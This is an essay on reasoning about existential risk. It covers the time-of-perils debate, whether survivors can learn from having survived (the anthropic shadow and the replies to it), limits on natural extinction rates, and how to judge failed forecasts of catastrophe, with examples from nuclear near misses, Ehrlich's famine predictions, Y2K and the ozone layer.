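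In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts from a much larger possible future population of 10^52. The blogger argues that even a 0.01 per cent chance of that figure leaves 10^48 expected people, so dividing the value of preventing extinction by a hundred hardly matters.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published on 26 December, replied that these probabilities need evidence. The versions of the hypothesis with the largest payoffs combine four claims:

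1. existential risk this century is very high, say 10 to 20 per cent;
2. it will fall quickly within a few centuries;
3. it will fall by a factor of perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand;
4. it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

He sees no obvious reason to give all four together a probability anywhere near 1 per cent. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. In his example, everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give that a probability below 10^-100. He adds that defenders of the far future's importance answer one objection after another in the same way, and must multiply by another small number each time.

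Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that the carols are far less credible than a fall in risk. He also complained that Thorstad's published paper had only called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which doesn't make its probability negligible. He is right. Even the 2022 working paper's stronger claim, that the hypothesis is "probably false", would still allow, say, a 30 per cent chance that it is true.

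Thorstad's four claims also support one another more than his list suggests. Pessimists already accept the first, and whatever could lower the risk a thousandfold might well keep it low. However, the payoff and the probability aren't independent. Each tenfold reduction in the later risk multiplies the gain by about ten, so the most extreme versions account for most of the average gain unless their probability shrinks just as fast. Participants in the Mathers discussion recommended a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which he concluded that the case for giving priority to the far future may rest either on plausible but non-obvious factual claims or on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

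People's intuitions about the probability of long-term survival depend on how the future is described. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain either way about whether humans will survive for a billion years. That view sounds modest, but an even chance of surviving that long requires an average extinction risk of about 7 in 100 million per century, and few people would call that figure modest if they saw it first.

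### A lower estimate or a lower risk

Survival can make the future look safer even if the danger never changes. One commenter compared this to sport. If you expect a team to win 30 per cent of its games and it wins more than half, the most likely explanation is that it was better than you thought, not that it was lucky. Similarly, in most of the worlds where humanity survives for 79 centuries, the risk was lower than a pessimist supposed.

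Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where the risk is 20 per cent in every century, or a safe one, where it is always 0.01 per cent. We would then estimate this century's risk at about 10 per cent. If survivors may treat their survival as ordinary evidence, their estimate will fall to about 2 per cent after ten centuries and 0.24 per cent after twenty. A graph of these estimates would look like the end of a time of perils, although the risk was constant in both worlds.

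The difference matters because cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains only 0.1 in either world. A careless calculation cuts the average risk of 10 per cent by a tenth, which adds one percentage point to our chance of survival, and multiplies that by the average value of surviving the century, about 5,000, to get 50. This is wrong because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The gain can be far above 0.1 only in worlds where the danger is temporary.

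This also limits an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when we are unsure which discount rate to use, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. Applied to extinction, the argument implies that a fair chance of a very low risk makes the expected future very long. In the example, the future is worth about 5,000 on average, compared with 9 if the risk were known to be 10 per cent. But a long expected future doesn't by itself make reducing the risk now valuable. In a discussion of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a participant adds that such models work poorly over long timescales because the underlying risk changes.

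### What could we observe within decades?

No record of survival could establish the low risk that the hypothesis predicts. To be 95 per cent confident from the record alone that the risk is below 0.01 per cent a century, we would need about 30,000 centuries without a catastrophe. But observers can check whether the supposed causes of a fall in risk are appearing.

Aschenbrenner's argument would gain support if rich countries spent a growing share of their income on preventing catastrophes, and if the new safety technologies did not create comparable dangers. For engineered diseases, researchers could compare how quickly defenders detect and contain an outbreak with how much skill and money an attacker needs. If attacks become easier faster than defence improves, the risk is rising. A settlement on Mars would count as insurance once it could survive without supplies from Earth. Repeated tests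 could show whether AI systems stop determined attackers reliably or only most of the time.

Near misses are also useful evidence, because people survive to report them. A fall in the number of serious near misses would be some evidence that the risk was falling, provided that governments hadn't become better at hiding them. If newly opened archives showed that the old near misses had not come very close to catastrophe, we should lower our estimate of the past danger, but that wouldn't be a reason to think the risk had fallen since.

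## What can survivors learn from having survived?

Anyone who reads Russell's list today belongs to a civilisation that survived. In an online discussion of the list, one participant thought this made it a poor example of a failed prediction, because extinction would leave nobody to look back on it, so survivors see a biased sample of outcomes. Another replied that the list allowed civilisation to survive only under a world government. We have survived without one, so the list was wrong even if our sample is biased.

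The first participant conceded this, but asked how far a reader's confidence should fall if they had given Russell's argument only an 80 per cent chance of being correct.

### Two ways to update

Suppose the reader is 80 per cent confident that Russell's list is nearly complete and gives the other 20 per cent to the view that it is far from complete. The two views have these invented probabilities for the year 2000, where "anything else" again means that civilisation survives without a world government:

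| Outcome | List nearly complete | List far from complete |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 45% | 20% |
| Barbarism | 20% | 10% |
| World government | 30% | 10% |
| Anything else | 5% | 60% |

"Anything else" happens. By ordinary updating, the probability that the list was nearly complete falls to

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%

A reader worried about the biased sample may prefer to compare only the cases in which civilisation survives. If the list is nearly complete, those cases have a total probability of 35 per cent, and "anything else" makes up 5/35 of them, or 14 per cent. If the list is far from complete, "anything else" makes up 60/70, or 86 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 6 instead of 12, and the reader's confidence that the list is nearly complete falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

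The two methods disagree only about whether survival is itself evidence. Survival was twice as probable if the list was far from complete, at 70 per cent against 35. A reader who learned only that civilisation had survived, and treated this as ordinary evidence, would go from 80 to 67 per cent. The absence of a world government would then take her from 67 to 25. The second method skips the first of these steps. (It also requires a decision about who counts as a survivor. If people living in barbarism could still read Russell, only extinction drops out, and the answer is 33 per cent.)

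If the 5 per cent were zero, as Russell's list strictly requires, both methods would give zero. So worries about biased samples matter only to someone who had given the missing outcome a probability above zero.

### The anthropic shadow

An *observation selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave no one to observe them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that such an effect leads us to underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that no observer could find in the record, because they would have kept observers from existing.

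Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens in a given period with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that humans exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and his co-authors consider a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening (P) and that observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving (Q). Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, which observers survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

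Ćirković and colleagues limit their claim to dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from records on Earth. Telescopes reduce the problem for asteroids and exploding stars. Human-made dangers mostly fall outside the argument because we can learn little about them from deep history. One exception is the risk from particle accelerators, which the physicists Hut and Rees dismissed in 1983 because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without disaster. They reply that this should not reassure us, because we could not have observed anything else.

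Selection can also guarantee that observers find a catastrophe in their past, if they would not exist without it. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, suggested that humans evolved only because the impact at the time the dinosaurs died out was within a narrow range of sizes.

For disasters that most people would survive, the effect is tiny even if we accept the model. If Q is 90 per cent and P is still 50 per cent, the factor is 1.06. A general nuclear war of the kind Russell expected in 1950, which would have left survivors, is much closer to this case than to the supervolcano.

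*Anthropic shadow*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum last edited in July 2022, presents the bias as established fact. By then a forum member had published a serious objection.

### Why the effect cancels out

The survivors in the example have too few eruptions in their past, but Toby Crisford showed in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that such a shortfall isn't always a reason to raise an estimate of the danger. On his imaginary planet, a catastrophe kills no one, but each one may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. After a million years, people who still have a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. They shouldn't correct for this, because a blue sky is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel exactly.

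The algebra is short. Divide history into n periods, with at most one eruption in each. The probability of exactly k eruptions, all of which life survives, is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Only the last factor, Q^k, involves survival, and it doesn't contain P. It is therefore the same for every eruption rate, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. This leaves the formula for estimating a coin's bias from k heads in n flips. Ćirković and colleagues use the same formula, with different letters, when they extend their model to a series of disasters, though they don't draw this conclusion from it.

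In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) makes the argument at greater length and separates it into three claims. First, long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Second, given that life has survived, the observed frequency of these events is evidence that their true rate is higher. Third, these two effects together leave an estimate close to the observed frequency.

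Some numbers make this easier to believe. Suppose there have been 11 periods with one eruption, the chance of surviving an eruption is 10 per cent, and the true rate is either one in eleven or one in two:

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
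| One eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

Getting one head in eleven coin flips would also favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. The argument for the shadow uses the second row but leaves out the first. Thomas describes this as base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when she interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

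He applies the same reasoning to events that nobody could survive. A coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row very probably has a low chance of heads. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be a little too low, but this is true of any event that hasn't happened yet, whether or not observers could survive it.

This is consistent with ordinary *survivorship bias*, the error of treating survivors as typical of the group they came from. How much a researcher can learn from survivors depends on how they came to be in his study. If he looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if he had picked ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all of them reached 100, that would be excellent evidence for the diet, even though no centenarian in either group could have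 died young.

### Does it matter that we couldn't have observed anything else?

The main disagreement is over whether finding out that you are alive differs from finding out that a tile is blue. In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post that relies on the anthropic shadow, Crisford asked why it should. The post's author answered that people can see either a blue tile or a red one, but can't observe being dead.

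Crisford answers it with a form of Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns that look the same, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. Jonas Moss, a commenter, at first held that this tells you nothing about which gun you picked, since you couldn't have observed the other result. If so, you shouldn't mind switching guns for a second round. But someone who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about one chance in 1,000, because switching means using the dangerous gun once. Anyone who wants to live should therefore treat surviving the first round as evidence that they picked the safer gun.

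Thomas uses a different comparison. Jack is a human whose ancestors survived a long series of possible eruptions. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and has studied the Earth's whole history. Jill could have found that the Earth was dead, but Jack couldn't have. Still, they can share every fact about the eruptions, and each knows that the other exists. The only thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack and not Jill, which is equally probable whatever the eruption rate is. So if Jill should believe that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

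A woman who read Russell's essay in 1950 and was still alive in 2001 is like the roulette player, because she existed when the danger began and survived it. Her survival clearly gives her new information, and her confidence in the list should fall to 25 per cent. Her granddaughter, born in 1980, would never have existed if there had been a fatal war in 1975. But the two women know the same history, so it would be strange if the granddaughter's confidence had to be 40 per cent.

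Will Howard, a forum user, thought he had found a case where Jack and Jill should act differently. In his game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and dies if the ball is red. After many rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Only players who have never drawn red get to choose, so Howard expected them to be too confident that red was rare. He later wrote a simulation and withdrew the objection. Players with dangerous jars mostly die before they reach the choice, so most of those who reach it have fairly safe jars, and Bayes' rule accounts for this exactly.

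### Which observers count?

The shadow can return under special assumptions about observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe the two best-known principles in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's existence supports any hypothesis that made it more probable. This tends to favour theories on which the universe contains many people. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as though she were a random member of a larger group of observers, her *reference class*. Deciding who belongs to that group is difficult.

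Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters worked out what each principle implies. In a simplified version of their example, the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent. The world lasts at most two years, each planet has one observer a year, and you find yourself in the second year. Out of 1,000 single-planet worlds, 250 of the 500 dangerous ones and 450 of the 500 safer ones reach the second year. So the probability that you are in a dangerous world should be 250/700, or 36 per cent.

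More planets complicate this. The table shows the probability that the risk is the higher one, if all planets face the same risk but survive or perish independently. The commenters Trammell and Lukas Finnveden calculated the rows for one and two planets, and the same method gives the rest.

| Principle | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 36% | 36% | 36% |
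| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| Self-sampling from people alive in year two | 36% | 43% | 50% |

The full anthropic shadow appears only in the bottom right cell, where we learn nothing from surviving and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Crisford had reached the same conclusion in his post. The argument works only if there are very many inhabited planets, so that someone is sure to reach the second year whatever the risk, and if the reference class includes only people at that stage of their planet's history.

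The first assumption may well be true, but the second is hard to defend. On the real Earth, "our stage" could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after people began to speak, and Crisford sees no reason to choose one of these. Using a wider class introduces the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity's future is probably short, because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history. Trammell thinks this argument accounts for the small rise in the middle row. But it is a different argument, and people who reject it can't use it to infer a shadow.

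Brewer and colleagues propose combining the two ideas by multiplying the probability that a person exists by the probability of picking her if she does. They hold that the choice of reference class then makes no real difference, provided the class is large enough for the question. They support this with informal arguments and leave the full theory for later. If they are right, a class that leaves out everyone from the first year is too small for a question about who survived that year.

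Thomas also needs an assumption, which is that in normal situations, people who know the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen. Someone who started out with no idea who or where she was might have to reason differently, because the event could change how many people exist. Thomas would rather keep the ordinary rule and accept whatever follows for that strange case. He expects some philosophers to disagree, but few would want their confidence in a coin toss to depend on the world's future population.

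The writer Scott Alexander asked how this fits with our living on a planet suited to life, since most planets probably aren't, and we surely shouldn't conclude from ours that they are. Trammell replied that the Earth's long record is evidence about the *Earth*. It gives us good reason to think supervolcanoes here are rarely fatal, but almost no reason to think so about planets elsewhere, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet that suits life.

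Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow, but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more about *anthropic fragility*, the possibility that a catastrophe that would sterilise the planet is long overdue, so that surprisingly small human actions, such as those that warm the climate, could set it off. A catastrophe can be overdue only if the danger builds up over time, because an eruption with a constant chance is no more likely after a long gap. Part of Turchin's warning doesn't depend on the shadow, since our ancestors' survival can't show how the planet will respond to something that nobody had done before.

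### How low is the natural risk of extinction?

If survival is evidence, humanity's long past should limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and identified the rates that would make humanity's survival so far unlikely.

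"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural extinction risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times less probable if the annual risk is one in 14,000 than if it is one in 100 million, so the paper treats one in 14,000 as an almost guaranteed upper limit. Survival is only ten times less probable at one in 87,000, which the paper treats as a likely limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000 a year, or a little over one in 10,000 per century. This is close to the figure for natural risk that Ord gave in *The Precipice*. The method covers even natural dangers that nobody has identified, because they would have threatened our ancestors too.

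The three researchers then looked for selection effects by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing language or writing, before they could study their own past. If this step happens by chance, with the same probability every year, correcting for it less than doubles the limits, even if the step is extremely unlikely in any one year. The correction is small because a species in great danger must reach the step quickly or not at all. If extinction typically takes 1,000 years, the few species that get as far as science will find that they are about 1,000 years old. Humans are at least 200,000 years old, so our risk was probably not that high.

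The correction can be severe if the step takes a *fixed* time. If no species could do science in less than 200,000 years, every species that studies its past would find a record at least that long, and with this method we could learn nothing about the risk from that record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, since almost all biological and cultural change involves some chance. They also checked their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human-like species, which is useful because we can observe the extinction of species other than our own.

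Thomas thinks no correction is needed even in the fixed-time case. The calculation assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and counts only what else their survival shows. But lasting that long is also evidence of a low risk. Including that evidence gives the original formula multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on μ, so Thomas gets the same limits as the paper he criticises. Anyone who rejects his argument can still accept those limits unless they believe in the fixed-time model.

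The same is true on a larger scale. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the Earth's fairly late formation, rather than our own survival, to bound the rate of cosmic disasters that destroy whole regions of space. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could prevent their formation. By Thomas's account, this method rules out an average gap between disasters of less than 2.5 billion years, with 95 per cent confidence. Treating our survival as ordinary evidence raises that limit to 4.5 billion years.

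These limits don't help much with nuclear weapons or AI, because they cover only dangers our ancestors faced. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. By the standard that gives a yearly limit of one in 87,000 for natural causes, surviving those 77 years rules out only a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war above about 3 per cent. The limit is weak because 77 years is a short time, and correcting for selection would not make it stronger.

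### "Every prediction of doom so far has failed"

People often dismiss new warnings of catastrophe by pointing to old ones that failed. Ryan Briggs, for example, observed that many people have predicted that the world would end or be overthrown by gods, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies that we can notice such failures only in worlds that didn't end, and that for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end.

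Survivors can learn from the failure of past extinction forecasts, even though no survivor could have seen one come true. The roulette player, too, can only find that her gun didn't fire, and she still learns something from it. Suppose there have been 20 forecasts that everyone would die by a certain date. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance of surviving all 20 dates was about one in a million. We did survive, so the forecasts were almost certainly less reliable than that.

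This argument has much less force against modest warnings. If each of the 20 forecasters had instead claimed a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and all of them had been right, the chance of surviving all 20 dates would have been 82 per cent. Survival would then be the likely result even if every forecast was correct, so a sceptic could not count it as 20 failures.

The old failures are also most informative about forecasts made in the same way. Twenty mistaken readings of scripture are good evidence against the twenty-first, but they have little bearing on a calculation of an asteroid's path. Briggs said in the comments that his main claim was about AI, and that warnings about it closely resemble religious prophecies of a messiah. If they do, that is some reason to ask whether people believe the warnings because the story is familiar. But the resemblance doesn't depend on anyone having survived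 earlier prophecies, and it can't show that a particular argument about AI is wrong.

The dispute does not affect forecasts of disasters that most people would survive. If someone predicts a famine, an economic collapse or a war that kills a tenth of the population, plenty of people will be left to check, whether or not the prediction comes true. So even a reader who rejects everything Thomas and Crisford say should accept that failed forecasts of such disasters count against the forecasters. A sceptic who wants to convince this reader should leave forecasts of extinction out of the count and include the famines and wars that people predicted correctly.

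## If a predicted catastrophe does not happen, was the forecast wrong?

The forecast was wrong if it said that the catastrophe would certainly happen by a date that has now passed. If the forecaster gave it a 90 per cent chance, its absence is evidence against her forecast but doesn't refute it. The strength of that evidence depends on what rival forecasters predicted. If a rival put the chance at 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in his favour. A reader who had thought her forecast nine times as likely to be right as his should now consider them equally likely.

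When two forecasters both give a catastrophe a low probability, one period without it is almost no evidence about which forecast is better. If one had said 2 per cent per period and the other 1 per cent, it would take about seventy periods without a catastrophe to favour the lower forecast by even 2 to 1.

Forecasters often say an event is certain and, when it does not happen, explain that they were describing a serious risk. Tetlock spent two decades collecting such explanations. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, describes how he began in the 1980s by watching American liberals who were sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives who were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, explain away what happened next.

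For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts in advance how probable various outcomes were if their own view was right, and how probable if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should change their mind, as CXO Advisory describes in its summary of the book. Many experts changed their minds much less than their earlier answers required. They said that the event had nearly happened, that they were only off on timing, that they had been unlucky, or that theirs was the right mistake to make. Collins notes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that people who had thought themselves good forecasters sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting.

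Bad luck is the easiest of these excuses to check, given enough forecasts. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90 per cent confident of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. Bad luck would explain about one miss in ten forecasts, but these experts missed about three in ten. Checking the other excuses requires evidence about the particular case.

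### "It nearly happened"

In December 1960, the British novelist C. P. Snow gave American scientists a lecture called *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. Snow had trained as a chemist and spent twenty years as a government official. He said the nuclear arms race could go one of two ways. The powers could accept some risk and restrict their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop nuclear tests. If they did not agree, China and several other states would have bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

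China tested a bomb in 1964, so Snow was right about that. But between his forecast and the end of 1970, no nuclear weapon went off by accident or in an attack.

A defender could point to Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a damaged American bomber dropped two nuclear bombs in January 1961, weeks after the lecture. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reports that five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified report according to which one simple low-voltage switch stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. This is good evidence for a near miss because it shows how little else had to go wrong.

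Petrov's false alarm is weaker evidence for Snow. It came in 1983, thirteen years after his deadline, so it can support his general view of the danger but not his forecast. The satellite system had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile. It's also unclear how close the alarm came to causing a nuclear war, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. In 1979 American computers showed a major Soviet attack after a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The officers who met to assess it stopped after six minutes because radar and satellites showed no attack.

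Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that may have risked nuclear war, and sorted the ways such a war could start into 14 scenarios, 11 of which involve a mistake. They decline to estimate how close any incident came, since experts disagree even about the famous ones. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine had his crew prepare a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped depth charges around them. In some accounts, Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, vetoed the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but that they were never close to firing deliberately.

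Analysts also disagree about the record of nuclear close calls as a whole. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals several times prevented disaster by disobeying instructions. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and judged them to range from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

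A long list of near misses supports the pessimist less than it seems to. Suppose all 60 incidents had the same independent chance of ending in war. If that chance was 10 per cent, the probability of avoiding war in all of them was about 0.2 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, the probability was 4.6 per cent, and if it was 1 per cent, 55 per cent. So most of the incidents were probably not very close, and some clearly weren't. The list includes an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist. But one or two could have been very close. If a single incident had an even chance of ending in war and the rest had almost none, the probability of avoiding war would have been about half.

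Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, complains that scholars have ignored the role of luck, though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. His earlier article *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in our control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. That seems right, since a government that credits its own skill for a lucky escape may take a bigger risk next time. Still, "we were lucky" means that the chance of disaster was substantial, and nobody can compare that claim with a forecast until the chance is given as a number.

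Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that nuclear war was more than 50 per cent likely over the previous 66 years, or a little over 1 per cent a year. *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reports that Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of war from a crisis like the Cuban one at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. Over fifty years, that comes to between about 1 and 22 per cent. These estimates are far apart, but a person who accepts any of them can agree that the danger was serious. None is close to the certainty Snow expressed in his ten-year forecast.

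Near misses should also affect how we judge people who predicted safety. If Goldsboro reduces the blame Snow deserves, it also reduces the credit deserved by anyone who told people in 1960 not to worry. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts commonly excused their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none of them excused other people's failed predictions that way.

### "The timing was off"

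Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, despite any emergency programmes. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere did kill several million people that decade. Later printings of the book gave the period as the 1970s and 1980s. In 2009, Ehrlich and his wife Anne thought that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been much too optimistic about the future.

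A forecaster who says he was only early is claiming that the catastrophe is still coming. If so, the conditions that lead to it should have been getting worse in the meantime. If a famine had only been delayed, for example, food supplies per person should have fallen. By the UN's figures, they rose from about 2,360 calories per day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s, while the population grew by billions.

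The best version of the excuse identifies what caused the delay and explains why it can't last. Ehrlich's defenders can do the first part, because farmers got much larger harvests from new varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation. Some of that irrigation may not last, because it drains underground water faster than rain replaces it. This argument is reasonable, but it's a new forecast and needs its own date, because without one the forecaster can always claim to be early.

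Ehrlich did once agree to a test with a fixed date. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues, the physicists John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They imagined buying $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all, at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

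World population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, more than in any earlier decade. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost almost 58 per cent of its value.

The terms of the bet made it clear who had won, but not what the result showed, because the two men disagreed about more than metal prices. Those prices depend on recessions, new mines and the collapse of cartels as well as on scarcity, and people can starve while metals are cheap. The result counted against Ehrlich's belief that growing populations would soon make resources scarcer. It was only indirect evidence about famine, but he had already been wrong about that, since the 1970s had ended without the famine he predicted for that decade.

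### "The warning worked"

A warning may lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. This is called a *self-defeating forecast*, and it can make a successful warning look like a mistaken one. The problem is smaller if the forecaster said "unless we act" at the start, because the forecast is then neither confirmed nor refuted when people act. But anyone whose prediction failed can say afterwards that the warning worked, so a critic needs to estimate what would have happened without it.

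Comparing places that acted with places that didn't helps show whether a forecast was wrong. Before 2000, many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The same was true in Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain.

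This comparison counts against the prediction of general collapse, but the two groups differed in other ways. The countries that started late could copy solutions that others had paid for, and used many of the same software packages, which the makers had already corrected. Some of them also depended less on old computers. Systems that nobody had repaired properly are more informative. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. The fault could therefore do serious harm, but the failures that occurred were local and didn't set off others. The repairs probably prevented many more local failures, but a general collapse was probably never going to happen.

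The ozone layer is a much better example of a catastrophe avoided because people heeded the forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned them. Because all countries share one atmosphere, none could show what damage would have occurred without the limits. But some damage was visible before the protocol, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. After 2012, new emissions of one banned gas, much of them from eastern China, broke the rules and slowed the gas's decline in the atmosphere. Those emissions fell again a few years later.

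In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world that had never limited CFCs. If production had grown by 3 per cent a year, two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The result depends on the model's chemistry, which scientists had tested independently of the forecast. Nobody had a comparable model of how a Y2K date error in one computer would make the others fail.

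Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he had written that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths. His warning also came too late to help raise money for developing the new wheat. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had begun breeding it in Mexico in the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were growing it before the book came out. Earlier warnings about hunger may well have helped to raise money for that work.

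Snow has a better defense. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Snow had asked for a test agreement "just as a token" of further restrictions. If the treaty counts as that agreement, his prediction of explosions never applied, because he was certain of them only if there was no agreement.

Snow based his certainty on the statistical argument that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode. He did not think tests would set them off. After the treaty, the two superpowers continued to test underground, and their combined stockpile was far larger in 1970 than in 1960. More states also had the bomb. By his own reasoning, the danger should have grown. The treaty therefore saves his forecast, as worded, from refutation but does little to support the argument behind it.

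### "It was right to err on the safe side"

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a strain of swine flu that seemed similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford's administration set out to vaccinate everyone in the United States. More than 40 million people had the injection before the government stopped the programme in December. There was no pandemic, and the vaccine appeared to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

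A precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if

probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution / loss from the disaster

If a disaster would be fifty times as bad as the precaution against it, it makes sense to act on any chance above 2 per cent. A government that acts on 5 per cent chances should expect 19 false alarms for every real disaster, and it will not have been a mistake to act on those false alarms.

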